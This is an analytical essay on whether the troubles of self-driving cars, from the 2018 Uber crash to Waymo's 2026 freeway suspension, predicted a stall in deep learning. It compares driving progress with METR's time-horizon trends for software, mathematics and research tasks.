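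Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely. People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, a problem known as automation complacency. The safety driver had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Until the autumn of 2017, two employees rode in each car, but Uber then cut the crew to one, partly to run more cars. It had cameras facing its safety drivers but seldom checked the recordings. When it did, mostly after a reported problem, it caught 18 people breaking the phone policy in less than a year and dismissed nine. Uber also had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager solely responsible for the risks of testing on public roads.

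The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It treated the software's mistakes mainly as risks Uber should have planned for, since anyone testing an unfinished system must expect it to fail.

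### What the crash showed about AI

Carmakers used deep learning for tasks like recognising pedestrians, so the classification errors are the failures most relevant to deep learning. Most of the others came from people's choices about tracking, braking and staffing, many of which Uber later changed. In Uber's own simulation, a September 2018 version of the software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber already knew the details of the crash it was rerunning, so the result is weak evidence of how the new software would handle a different pedestrian. But it does suggest that the crash was not caused by a permanent limit of the technology.

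Uber's design choices were arguably symptoms of weak AI themselves. Uber delayed emergency braking because it did not trust its software to distinguish real hazards from imaginary ones, and it needed a safety driver for the same reason. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but it was driving a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. The crash is fair evidence that Uber's perception software was not ready to drive unsupervised in 2018, but weak evidence about Waymo's cars, which a different company built, and even weaker evidence about AI in translation or medicine.

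News reports tended to put the software first. KQED's *Safety Agency*, an early report on the investigation, had a headline saying that the car "Detected Pedestrian But Didn't Slow". On 7 November 2019, twelve days before the NTSB met to determine the probable cause, KPBS (2019) opened with the car's failure to recognise a jaywalking pedestrian and then described the braking design. Streetsblog California's article that day was headlined *Uber's software flaws led to fatal crash* (2019), though it also described Uber's lack of a safety plan and its decision to reduce the crew.

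These reports were right that the software had failed badly. But a reader who remembered only the headlines would have missed the roles of the safety driver and Uber's management, the main subjects of the NTSB's findings. By 2023 the story had become simpler. An article reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *Self driving cars hit the wall* (2023) mentioned the television show, then explained that "Fatally, the computer could not interpret this confusing array of objects". Popular Science's AI winter article had cited the death fifteen months before the NTSB reached its conclusions about the cause.

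## How did late robotaxis become evidence that deep learning was stalling?

On 28 May 2018, ten weeks after the Uber crash, Piekniewski wrote that an AI winter was on its way. He called the crash "by far the biggest pin punching through the AI bubble". Over the next seventeen months, The Verge, Popular Science, Brooks and The Economist all drew lessons about AI from the trouble with self-driving cars. The lessons differed a lot, and only Piekniewski argued outright that deep learning was already in decline.

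### Piekniewski's evidence

Piekniewski was a computer-vision researcher at Koh Young Research America, according to *Get ready for AI winter* (2018), the Data Science at Home podcast's interview with him that June. His main evidence that deep learning was stalling came from self-driving cars. NVIDIA had promoted the idea that a single network could learn to drive, yet in California's latest disengagement reports its cars could not go ten miles without a disengagement. Tesla had not made its promised coast-to-coast drive, and Musk had admitted in February that it would have needed special code for that one route. Piekniewski thought the Uber car should have avoided whatever was in front of it instead of spending seconds identifying it.

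Piekniewski also looked for signs outside driving. Andrew Ng, a prominent deep-learning researcher, had posted 0.8 tweets a day in 2016 but only 0.26 in the first months of 2018. DeepMind had produced nothing "breathtaking" since AlphaGo Zero, a later version of its Go program, and the research company OpenAI had been fairly quiet. He called such signs "just the body language", and they were weak evidence. By Piekniewski's own figures, Ng had posted only 0.32 tweets a day in 2015, when the boom was at full strength.

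Piekniewski's evidence about computing power was more serious because it had nothing to do with cars. Using a chart from OpenAI, he argued that networks built after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, had gained little at classifying images despite using up to 100 times the computing power. In *AI update, late 2019*, Piekniewski (2019) added that the computing power available to AI had grown about 10,000-fold since 2015, while accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had barely moved.

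If that had been true of deep learning in general, it would have been a good reason to expect a stall. But Piekniewski himself had described ImageNet as "effectively solved", which left little room for improvement. The largest projects on OpenAI's chart were also for translation and games, so much of the extra computing power had never gone into classifying photographs. He conceded that ImageNet accuracy was probably not the best measure. Language was a better one, but in the same update he dismissed OpenAI's newly released GPT-2, an ancestor of ChatGPT, as a machine for manufacturing gibberish.

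*AI winter addendum* (Piekniewski, 2018) reported that the May post had well over 100,000 views after nine days. VentureBeat (2018) published an edited version of the post. In October, *AI winter* (Piekniewski, 2018) put the total at nearly a quarter of a million views and listed Bloomberg, Forbes and the BBC among the outlets that had picked it up. Piekniewski thought this popularity was almost proof in itself that something was going on behind the scenes. It showed that many people had doubts about AI, but it also means that some of those who agreed with him that summer were repeating him. Popular Science cited him in August, and Mind Matters' *Self-driving cars hit an unnoticed pothole* quoted him alongside The Verge's article.

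The October update had plenty of new evidence about cars. Reuters had found that Cruise's vehicles struggled to tell whether objects were moving, and a source at GM said, "Nothing is on schedule." Tesla had removed its "full self-driving" option from the order menu. The update had less evidence about the rest of AI. The best was a tweet by François Chollet, who created the deep-learning toolkit Keras. Chollet thought progress was the slowest in five years, even though about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014.

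Piekniewski also wrote that AI had still not solved Montezuma's Revenge, an old video game that learning programs had long failed to beat. On 1 November he added a correction, because OpenAI had just solved it.

He never gave a date for an AI winter, which he compared to a stock market crash, almost certain to happen but impossible to time. He was "fairly positive" that it was coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later".

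### From The Verge to The Economist

Brandom (2018) was more careful in *Self-driving cars are headed toward an AI roadblock*, published in The Verge on 3 July. He reported a growing concern among experts that it might take years, "if not decades", before self-driving systems could reliably avoid accidents. He asked whether the cars would keep improving, as image search had, or get stuck, as he thought chatbots had. Marcus, the main sceptic he quoted, compared the cars to "a scientific experiment where we don't know the answer".

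Brandom wrote that sceptics could see progress "already reaching a plateau" in the disengagement reports. That was a fair reading of Waymo's 2017 figures, when its disengagements per mile fell by only about 9%. But they fell by almost half in the twelve months to November 2018, which included the month he was writing.

Only Popular Science, among the main texts, said how fast the cars would have to improve. Andrew Moore, the Carnegie Mellon dean, had said that launching in the early 2020s would require safety drivers' interventions to fall by more than 60% every year, and he didn't believe progress was anywhere near that fast. Popular Science put the actual improvement at 20% in some years and single digits in others. Interventions would fall a hundredfold in about five years at 60% a year, but would take about 21 years to do so at 20%. Waymo's 17% improvement in 2019 was close to the 20%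 rate. Moore's figures supported scepticism about launch dates, but he was measuring one application, and nobody in the article offered similar figures for speech or translation.

Brooks's *AGI Has Been Delayed* followed in May 2019. It was about artificial general intelligence, a much more distant goal than progress in deep learning over the next few years.

In October The Economist asked what had happened to the cars, in an article that also ran in the Star Tribune as *So where are all those driverless cars?* (2019). It described them as an intended "flagship for the power of AI" whose struggles offered lessons in the technology's limits, though it also called recent progress in machine learning "transformative". It concluded that humanlike intelligence remained distant and that a completely autonomous car was not imminent, but it did not predict that deep learning would stall.

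Three arguments run through these texts. Nobody set them out as formally as this, and the shared-weakness argument in particular has to be pieced together from several writers:

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Closest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showcase | Self-driving cars are AI investors' biggest bet. The bet is failing. Investors who lose it will desert AI as a whole. | Funding collapses, and the field with it | Piekniewski |
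| Shared weakness | Self-driving cars are late because deep learning is brittle and learns slowly. Its other uses have the same weaknesses. | Deep learning will stall elsewhere too | Brandom |
| Lower bound | An AGI could drive anywhere a person can. No machine will do that for 30 to 50 years. | AGI is at least 30 to 50 years away | Brooks |

### If the showcase fails, does the money leave?

Some readers of the May post objected that AI already had profitable uses. Piekniewski granted that it worked for image search and speech recognition, but argued that a winter comes when people have invested more than the technology can return, regardless of what it currently earns. He thought autonomous vehicles were the "focal point" of the investment and the application least likely to work. He predicted that each death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of venture capitalists likely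 to invest in AI.

Piekniewski gave no figures for how much of the money had gone into cars. He was largely right that the cars would disappoint, at least by the dates companies had announced. His argument was weaker where it assumed that disappointed investors would abandon the rest of AI. Machine translation researchers in the 1960s had depended on government sponsors, who could end the work if they lost patience. In 2018 Google and Facebook were paying for much of the research, and by Piekniewski's own account they already had working applications, so a late robotaxi gave Google no reason to stop improving its image search.

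Piekniewski also argued that hype lags behind events, so a winter is recognized only long after early funding has dried up. This is partly true, but it meant that optimistic headlines could never count as evidence against his prediction. Investment is a better test. Grunewald (2023), in *The prospect of an AI winter*, defines a winter as a fall of at least 50% in yearly global investment in AI.

Investment began to shift in 2019, though not as Piekniewski had predicted. In June Apple took over the self-driving start-up Drive.ai, reportedly days before it would have run out of cash. In September Morgan Stanley cut its valuation of Waymo by 40%, to $105 billion, because of delays in the technology. But Microsoft promised OpenAI $1 billion that year. Piekniewski reported all three events in his November update and treated the Microsoft deal as more hype, because much of the money was rumoured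 to be going back to Microsoft as fees for computing. Even so, Microsoft was increasing its bet on general AI research while investors were losing confidence in self-driving cars.

Tech Brew's *Despite Tech Challenges, AI Is Not Experiencing a "Winter" in 2020* (2020) said that progress in AI might be slowing but that there was no winter, because companies were still making deals. Its example was Volkswagen's $2.6 billion investment in Argo AI, a self-driving company. Investors had not given up on the cars by mid-2020, so the showcase argument had not yet been properly tested. The headline of Vanian (2021), *A.I. avoids a long, cold winter*, was equally favourable to AI in September 2021.

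In 2022, Waymo was worth about $30 billion based on its latest funding round, down from the $175 billion analysts had estimated in 2018. Aurora, Urmson's company, had lost more than 85% of its value since the year before. In October, Oreskovic described this as self-driving's own winter and compared it with the AI winter of the 1970s. Funding for self-driving cars had collapsed, as Piekniewski expected, but the rest of AI did not collapse with it, and ChatGPT came out before the end of the year.

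In *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality*, Piekniewski (2021) revisited his forecast from a year and a half earlier that the end of the self-driving dream would be the final blow to the deep-learning boom. He acknowledged that this was taking longer than he had expected but was "still pretty convinced" that it would happen.

He forecast cars much better than AI, which he was pessimistic about just before the boom. In November 2019 he correctly predicted that there would be no fully autonomous Teslas in 2020, and most likely none until at least 2024. He also thought that without a scientific breakthrough, self-driving cars were probably decades away, apart from some slow local services such as campus shuttles. Waymo had already gone well beyond that by May 2025, when it had 1,500 cars.

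### Did the cars expose a weakness in all deep learning?

The shared-weakness argument is about the technology, so it could be right even if investors stayed confident. It starts from a distinction Marcus drew for Brandom between interpolation and generalization. A network trained on thousands of pictures labelled "ocelot" can classify a new picture by interpolation. Recognising an ocelot after training only on house cats and jaguars takes generalization, and deep learning was poor at that.

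Brandom asked whether driving mostly requires interpolation. If it does, a company can expect fewer crashes as it collects more miles. But if every serious accident involves something new, earlier miles don't prepare the car for it, and crashes never become rarer.

Several studies showed this weakness. Brandom described one in which networks labelled the same polar bear as a baboon, a mongoose or a weasel in different frames of a video, because of minor shifts in the background. Piekniewski listed several other papers. In one, researchers collected new test images to resemble those in CIFAR-10, a standard collection, and existing models performed substantially worse on them. Another showed that changing a single pixel could fool a network.

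Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, acknowledged its limits at the field's main conference in December 2019. "We have machines that learn in a very narrow way," he said, adding that they needed much more data than people did, according to a Wired report quoted by Mind Matters (2019). A system with superhuman skill at one video game could not play any other.

The Economist illustrated slow learning by noting that most people need a few dozen hours to learn to drive, while Waymo's cars had covered more than 10 million miles and still fell short. At 25 miles an hour, that is 400,000 hours, or roughly ten thousand times as long. The comparison shows less than it seems to, because Waymo's total measures how far its fleet had driven, mostly for testing, and not how much driving the software needed to learn from. ChauffeurNet trained on about 60 days of driving. A learner driver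 has also spent sixteen years or more watching how people and objects move. The Economist's stronger point was that people can adapt what they learned in Phoenix to rush hour in Bangkok, which no self-driving car could do.

Most of the critics' description of deep learning in 2018 and 2019 was sound. To justify predicting a general stall, they would also have had to show that these weaknesses were delaying the cars, that they would do as much damage in other applications, and that they were not shrinking.

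The cars are a doubtful case even for the first of these. At Tempe, both the software's classification errors and Uber's decisions about tracking and braking mattered. Mary Cummings of Duke University told Brandom that perception and decision are hard to separate, since Uber had restricted the braking because the sensors gave too many false alarms. That is a good reason to blame the networks for part of the problem, but we can't tell from it how large a part.

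Ng, who sat on the board of Drive.ai, wanted to make the problem easier. When Brandom asked whether a car could cope with a pedestrian on a pogo stick, Ng thought many could if the person was using a crosswalk, but he would rather ask people "to be lawful and considerate" than build AI for every such case. His answer shows that when robotaxis arrive depends partly on what cities and pedestrians are willing to change, as well as on how well networks generalize.

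Marcus had explained why the damage would vary between applications. At an MIT seminar in November 2017, he said that 80% accuracy might be good enough for advertising or recommendations but not for medical diagnosis or driverless cars, according to MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI’s Limitations* (2017). He later told Martin Ford, in an interview published by Packt, that even 99.99% would be much worse than human drivers. He didn't specify 99.99% of what, but a car that made one decision a second at that accuracy would make a mistake about every two hours and 47 minutes. The same error rate would be excellent for a translator, who would get one word in 10,000 wrong. If Marcus was right about accuracy, brittleness could keep robotaxis off the road for years while doing little harm to products whose users can ignore or correct a mistake.

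In 2018, the most important thing to know about deep learning's weaknesses was whether they were shrinking, and this was also the hardest to find out. Fooling a network by changing one pixel shows that it is fragile, but not whether next year's network will be less so. To find that out, critics needed to measure performance on several tasks over several years, but they mostly had examples of failure.

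Their most confident example outside driving was chatbots. "We were promised chat bots in 2015," Marcus said, "but they're not any good because it's not just a matter of collecting data." Brandom concluded that deep learning "just couldn't make that kind of chat bot", meaning one that responds to what a person is saying. This was true of the chatbots people had tried by 2018. But it was also the shared-weakness argument's clearest prediction about another field, and ChatGPT, a deep-learning system trained on huge amounts of text, proved it wrong little more than four years later.

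In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus reviews statements he made in 2022 about the limits of deep learning and marks most of them "Still true". One was that machines were still a long way from genuinely understanding human language. He may be right, but a statement like this can stay true while machines improve enormously, so it doesn't show whether progress has stalled. He was bolder in his essay on the cars, where he expected "reprises" of their troubles in automated doctors, virtual assistants and home robots unless researchers found new ways of handling rare situations.

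### Brooks's lower bound

Brooks needed no theory of what was wrong with deep learning. A machine with human-level general intelligence ought to be able to drive a car, he reasoned, so AGI cannot arrive before self-driving cars do. When a reader wondered whether an AGI would necessarily be able to drive, he replied that a machine unable to do things humans can be taught to do is not as general as a human. If $T$ stands for the year in which something first becomes possible, his claim is

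$$T_{\text{AGI}} \ge T_{\text{driving}}$$

where "driving" means level 5. The form of the argument is valid. If level 5 is impossible before 2049, so is AGI.

Brooks took the date from Urmson's estimate of "30 to 50 years", which from 2019 means 2049 to 2069. But Urmson gave that figure in The Verge's interview *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars?*, where he was talking about how long the cars would take to spread. He told Slate that June that the cars would be in a handful of cities in five to ten years and "everywhere" in 30 to 50, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* Elsewhere he pointed out that companies would need years to build the vehicles once the technology worked.

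This undermines the argument more than it may seem to. Cars that can drive everywhere must exist before they can be everywhere, so Urmson's figure sets a latest date for the capability:

$$T_{\text{driving}} \le T_{\text{everywhere}} \approx 2049\text{ to }2069$$

Brooks needed an earliest date. Put the two inequalities together and AGI could come in 2035 or 2135 without contradicting either.

Brooks insisted in the comments that Urmson had meant level 5. He might be right that the last difficult roads would come near the end of the phase-in. But Urmson didn't say so, and in the interview he treated levels 4 and 5 together as the point when a passenger could sleep in the car. Brooks also thought Urmson was too optimistic about true level 5. But then the argument rests on Brooks's own forecast, and Urmson's authority as someone who builds the cars doesn't support it.

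Even with 2049 as the earliest date, the bound rules out less than Brooks suggested. It does rule out the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 and the 5 to 10 years expected by 37% of respondents at a 2018 conference on the subject. But Brooks also called the experts in Martin Ford's book "on average wildly optimistic", and their average date for AGI was 2099, at least thirty years later than any date in Urmson's range. That criticism depends on his additional belief that driving is "a very low bound", with AGI far beyond it. Late robotaxis don't support that belief, though he may have had good reasons for it.

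A delay in self-driving cars should often leave a forecast of AGI unchanged. Someone who expected self-driving cars in 2020 and AGI in 2099 could move the cars to 2040 without changing the AGI date. The delay matters only to people who expected AGI so soon that the cars might now come after it.

Brooks told a reader that his title was "a self-serving attempt at irony", since only the perceived date of AGI had moved. He said he had picked his own date, 2300, to show how inane it was to predict one. He kept reporting on the cars even when the news went against his scepticism. In 2022, he described taking three rides in one evening in Cruise cars with no driver, though he still counted no Tesla robotaxis. His later warning of an AI winter, which IFLScience headlined *The AI winter is coming in 2024, a top scientist predicts*, came after a year of excitement about language models and didn't depend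 on cars.

The bound also applies only to machines that can do everything a person can. A program that writes software or proves theorems but cannot park a car is not an AGI by Brooks's definition, so his argument doesn't limit when such a program might arrive or how good it might become. Even if AGI is fifty years away, deep learning could still transform one field after another.

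## Did progress in driving predict progress in the rest of AI?

Progress in driving mostly did not predict progress in the rest of AI. Both continued after 2018, but at such different speeds that a forecast for language, software or mathematics based on self-driving cars would have been badly wrong. People still disagree about whether the cars offer a narrower lesson about how far an impressive demonstration is from a product that works every day.

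### Robotaxis in late 2026

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's taxis were giving more than half a million rides a week. In late 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service in Chandler, it was aiming for 100 a week. Ridership has therefore doubled about every six months on average. Growth from such a small base always looks fast, and this growth took money, permits and many cars as well as better software. Still, whether progress in driving looks fast or disappointing depends on whether one counts rides or missed launch dates.

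Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculated that they had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The reduction was larger for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026).

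Those figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, while its benchmark for human drivers was about 1,026 over the same distance, or 3.8 per million miles. The national statistics that RAND used in 2016 come to less than 0.8 reported injuries per million miles. Crashes are more frequent per mile on city streets than on country roads, and many minor ones are never reported to the police. A higher benchmark is therefore reasonable, but the 82% figure depends heavily on it.

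The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison over roughly 50 million miles. It found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data on self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. That is a good reason to doubt the exact percentage. But two analyses with different methods both found a large gap in Waymo's favor, so its cars are probably safer than human drivers on the roads where they operate.

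Self-driving cars can't yet operate everywhere. On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's commercial service and driverless testing from freeways, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break. The DMV called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country, its second such pause of the year. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The California restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, KQED's *‘Hazard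 to Public Safety’* (2026) reported.

Self-driving looked easiest on freeways. Dickmanns's van drove itself on a motorway in 1987 and NVIDIA's neural network steered a car on a highway in 2016, but both were only following a lane. A police officer holding back traffic is a much rarer problem, but it caused the leading robotaxi company to stop driving on freeways nearly forty years after Dickmanns's drive.

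### Language, software and mathematics

Language was the first field where progress differed from progress in driving. Piekniewski dismissed GPT-2 as a gibberish machine in November 2019, and OpenAI released ChatGPT three years later. By April 2026, researchers were having trouble finding hard enough tests, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The leading models scored too close to the maximum on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, for the exam to show which model was better. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions written by specialists, scores had risen from 13.4% to 44.7%.

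For software, one measure covers most of the period. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model succeeds at on half its attempts. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and the model is usually much faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour by March 2025. At that rate, it would have been a few seconds in early 2019, when the car companies were starting to give up their deadlines.

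Progress then sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the best time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for its predecessor, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". November's figure of 27 hours suggests that her original guess was about right, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. She worried about underestimating progress, whereas people had learned from self-driving cars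 to worry about overestimating it, because forecasts for the cars were nearly always too early.

AI progressed at least as fast in mathematics. METR estimated in 2025 that AI's time horizon on problems like those in the AIME, a difficult American contest for school students, was doubling about every three months.

### How METR put driving on the same scale

That estimate comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 study that also included self-driving cars. METR ran no new experiments. It took public scores from existing benchmarks, estimated how long each task would take a person, and fitted the same kind of curve that it uses for software. Leaving out a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, the curve is

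$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is one half. The slope $\beta$ describes how much harder long tasks are than short ones. It averages about 0.6 on METR's software tasks, so each doubling of a model's time horizon multiplies its odds of success on a given task by about 1.8.

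METR needed a different method for cars because their driving isn't scored on a list of tasks. It counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. The data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys of Tesla owners with records from two apps. The site gives the average distance between disengagements for each version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which drivers must supervise. METR dropped the versions with few recorded miles, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways.

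The result is a mean time between disengagements, $M$. If the risk of a disengagement is the same in every minute, the chance of driving for a time $t$ without one is $e^{-t/M}$. The time horizon is the drive on which that chance falls to one half:

$$e^{-h/M} = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = M \ln 2 \approx 0.69\,M$$

Suppose a car averages 80 miles between disengagements and drives equal distances at 30 and 60 miles an hour. Its average speed is 40 miles an hour, so the average time between disengagements, $M$, is two hours, and the time horizon is about 83 minutes. The time horizon is shorter than $M$ because a few very long runs without a disengagement raise the average.

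By this measure, the time horizon of Tesla's cars was doubling about every 20 months. Time horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. METR found no field, including driving, in which progress had clearly fallen below an exponential rate. The writers who saw delays in self-driving cars as a sign of stagnation were therefore wrong, since the cars were improving steadily and the rest of AI was improving faster.

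The study also found that AI can be far behind in one field and still improve there about as fast as in others. When AI agents had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, their time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, but were growing at a similar rate. They were about two years behind. Their poor performance alone didn't show how quickly they were approaching the level that models had already reached in those other fields.

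### Five years at each rate

Small differences in doubling time lead to very large differences in growth over a few years. The table illustrates this with how much a time horizon would grow in five years if it kept doubling at a constant rate, which is not a forecast.

| Doubling time | Example | Doublings in five years | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Tesla's cars | 3 | 8-fold |
| 7 months | Software, 2019 to 2025 | 8.6 | About 380-fold |
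| 6 months | Slow end of METR's range for software and reasoning | 10 | About 1,000-fold |
| 4 months | Software since 2024 | 15 | About 33,000-fold |
| 2 months | Fast end of the same range | 30 | About a billion-fold |

With a doubling time of four months, five years of progress is about 4,000 times as much as with a doubling time of 20 months. The last row is a reason to be cautious about all of these extrapolations, because a billion-fold increase would take a model from hour-long tasks to tasks that take a person more than 100,000 years.

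Comparing a shorter period requires less extrapolation. The 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026 were long enough for one doubling at Tesla's rate. Over the same period, METR's figure for software rose from about an hour to as much as 27 hours. The change of tasks makes that ratio imprecise, but it would have to be wrong by more than a factor of ten for software to have improved as slowly as the cars.

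### How far to trust the comparison

Crowd-sourced records are a weak basis for the driving figure. Tesla owners choose when to switch the software on, and METR acknowledged that they may use it only in conditions they know it can handle. If owners started using it in harder conditions as it improved, the tracker would understate its progress. Owners also decide when to take over, without the training test drivers get.

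METR thought a bigger problem was that its data came from Tesla, since Waymo was probably far ahead. It left Waymo out because the company doesn't publish suitable figures. California's old disengagement reports allow a rough check. Waymo went from about 5,100 miles per disengagement in 2016 to 13,219 in 2019, doubling about every 26 months. The reports had serious faults and three years is a short period, but they give no reason to think that Waymo was improving nearly as fast as AI was on software tasks.

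The human times for the other fields are rough as well:

| Field | How METR estimated the time a person needs |
|---|---|
| METR's own software tasks | Skilled people attempted most of them |
| Programming contests | A METR researcher's approximate times on practice problems |
| Mathematics exercises | The same researcher's times on 28 questions |
| AIME | The length of the exam, adjusted for how many people solve each question |
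| Science questions | The average of two experts' estimates |
| Driving | Distance divided by an assumed speed |

The adjustment for AIME makes a big difference. METR divided the time for each question by the share of people who get it right. On METR's assumptions, a strong contestant would spend about 24 minutes on the last question and solve it one time in ten, so it counts as a task of about four hours. This is a defensible way to describe difficulty, but a four-hour problem in this sense is very different from four hours of driving.

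Even in software, doubling the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of software's early lead over driving came from these easier gains, but the growth since March 2025 did not, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

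The growth rate is at least less uncertain than the time horizons themselves. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) pointed out that its estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Some errors could change a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. These uncertainties don't explain a fivefold gap between doubling times of 4 and 20 months.

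It is harder to say whether the two time horizons measure the same thing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR wants tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, a ten-hour drive looks more like a long series of short tasks, since most of what happens in the third hour has no bearing on the ninth. The driving figure mainly measures reliability, while the software figure also measures how complicated a task a model can complete.

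In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 13,219 miles per disengagement, which converts to a time horizon of about 300 hours at METR's city speed of 30 miles an hour. Waymo was not yet offering driverless rides to the general public that year, even though by this conversion its cars were already more than ten times ahead of the best software agents in November 2026. Driverless cars arrived late because they needed a much longer time horizon than almost any office job would require.

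### Is driving slow, or is real work slow?

METR expects benchmarks to be easier for AI than real work in the same field, because they are easy to run and score, and therefore to train on. Driving was the only activity in the study that took place outside a benchmark, and it was also the one where AI improved most slowly. Driving may be an unusually slow field, or AI may improve more slowly outside benchmarks in every field. If the second explanation is right, self-driving cars were a better guide to practical progress than the software tasks were.

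Naam (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their employees' work. He found that extrapolations from METR's chart put the length of task that models complete 80% of the time at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

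In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The odds of success therefore rose from about 0.3 to 0.85. With METR's average slope of 0.6, that increase corresponds to about 1.75 doublings of the time horizon in seven months, or one every four months.

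This conversion is rough, because staff may have changed which tasks they handed over, and Naam's slower growth rate is for a shorter period and a stricter success rate. But it suggests that models' time horizons on real research work are shorter than on benchmarks by a mostly constant factor. A model with a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's tasks has one of roughly three hours on a researcher's actual work, and both numbers seem to be rising quickly. If that holds up, self-driving cars improved slowly more because of difficulties particular to driving than because they had to work in the real world.

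Progress may be different on work that nobody can check automatically. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The rest of AI has progressed quickly in some areas and slowly in others, and driving predicted the pace of the fast areas especially badly.

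### Christiano's case that driving is unusual

In July 2023, after losing his bets on robotaxis, Paul Christiano objected to the common assumption that driving is an easy problem that AI should solve many years before it can automate software engineering. He argued that driving feels easy to people because evolution made them excellent at seeing the world and reacting to it quickly, but that it could be as hard for a machine as the work of an engineer or scientist, or harder. He insisted that he wasn't making excuses after the fact, because long before 2016 researchers had already stopped assuming that perception was the easy part.

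He also thought people were reading too much into one example when they concluded reliability would hold AI back everywhere. Driving requires an unusual degree of vigilance. Most minutes behind the wheel are easy, but the driver must not make a mistake in the rare moments that aren't. A software engineer can think for a while, write tests and fix what fails, and never has to make thousands of snap judgments in a row with no chance to check them. He suggested that when exceptional moments matter in other jobs, it is more often because they are opportunities.

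Other differences support the same conclusion, including a car's reliance on a small onboard computer, the shortage of examples of rare events, and the public's low tolerance for harm from machines.

Christiano accepted part of the pessimists' case. The gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" had been much larger than he guessed from outside the field, and he expected the same throughout machine learning. He also gave more weight to sceptical forecasts than before. But he still saw about a 30% chance that AI would match the economic impact of cheap simulations of human experts by July 2033.

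If he was right, AI should have become useful in software well before it was reliable enough for a robotaxi, and its progress in software should have been largely unrelated to progress in driving.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022 and takes many of his intuitions about AI from it. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why the cars had taken a decade. Karpathy replied that they still weren't finished. He remembered that a ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014 went perfectly, and that he thought then the technology was very close.

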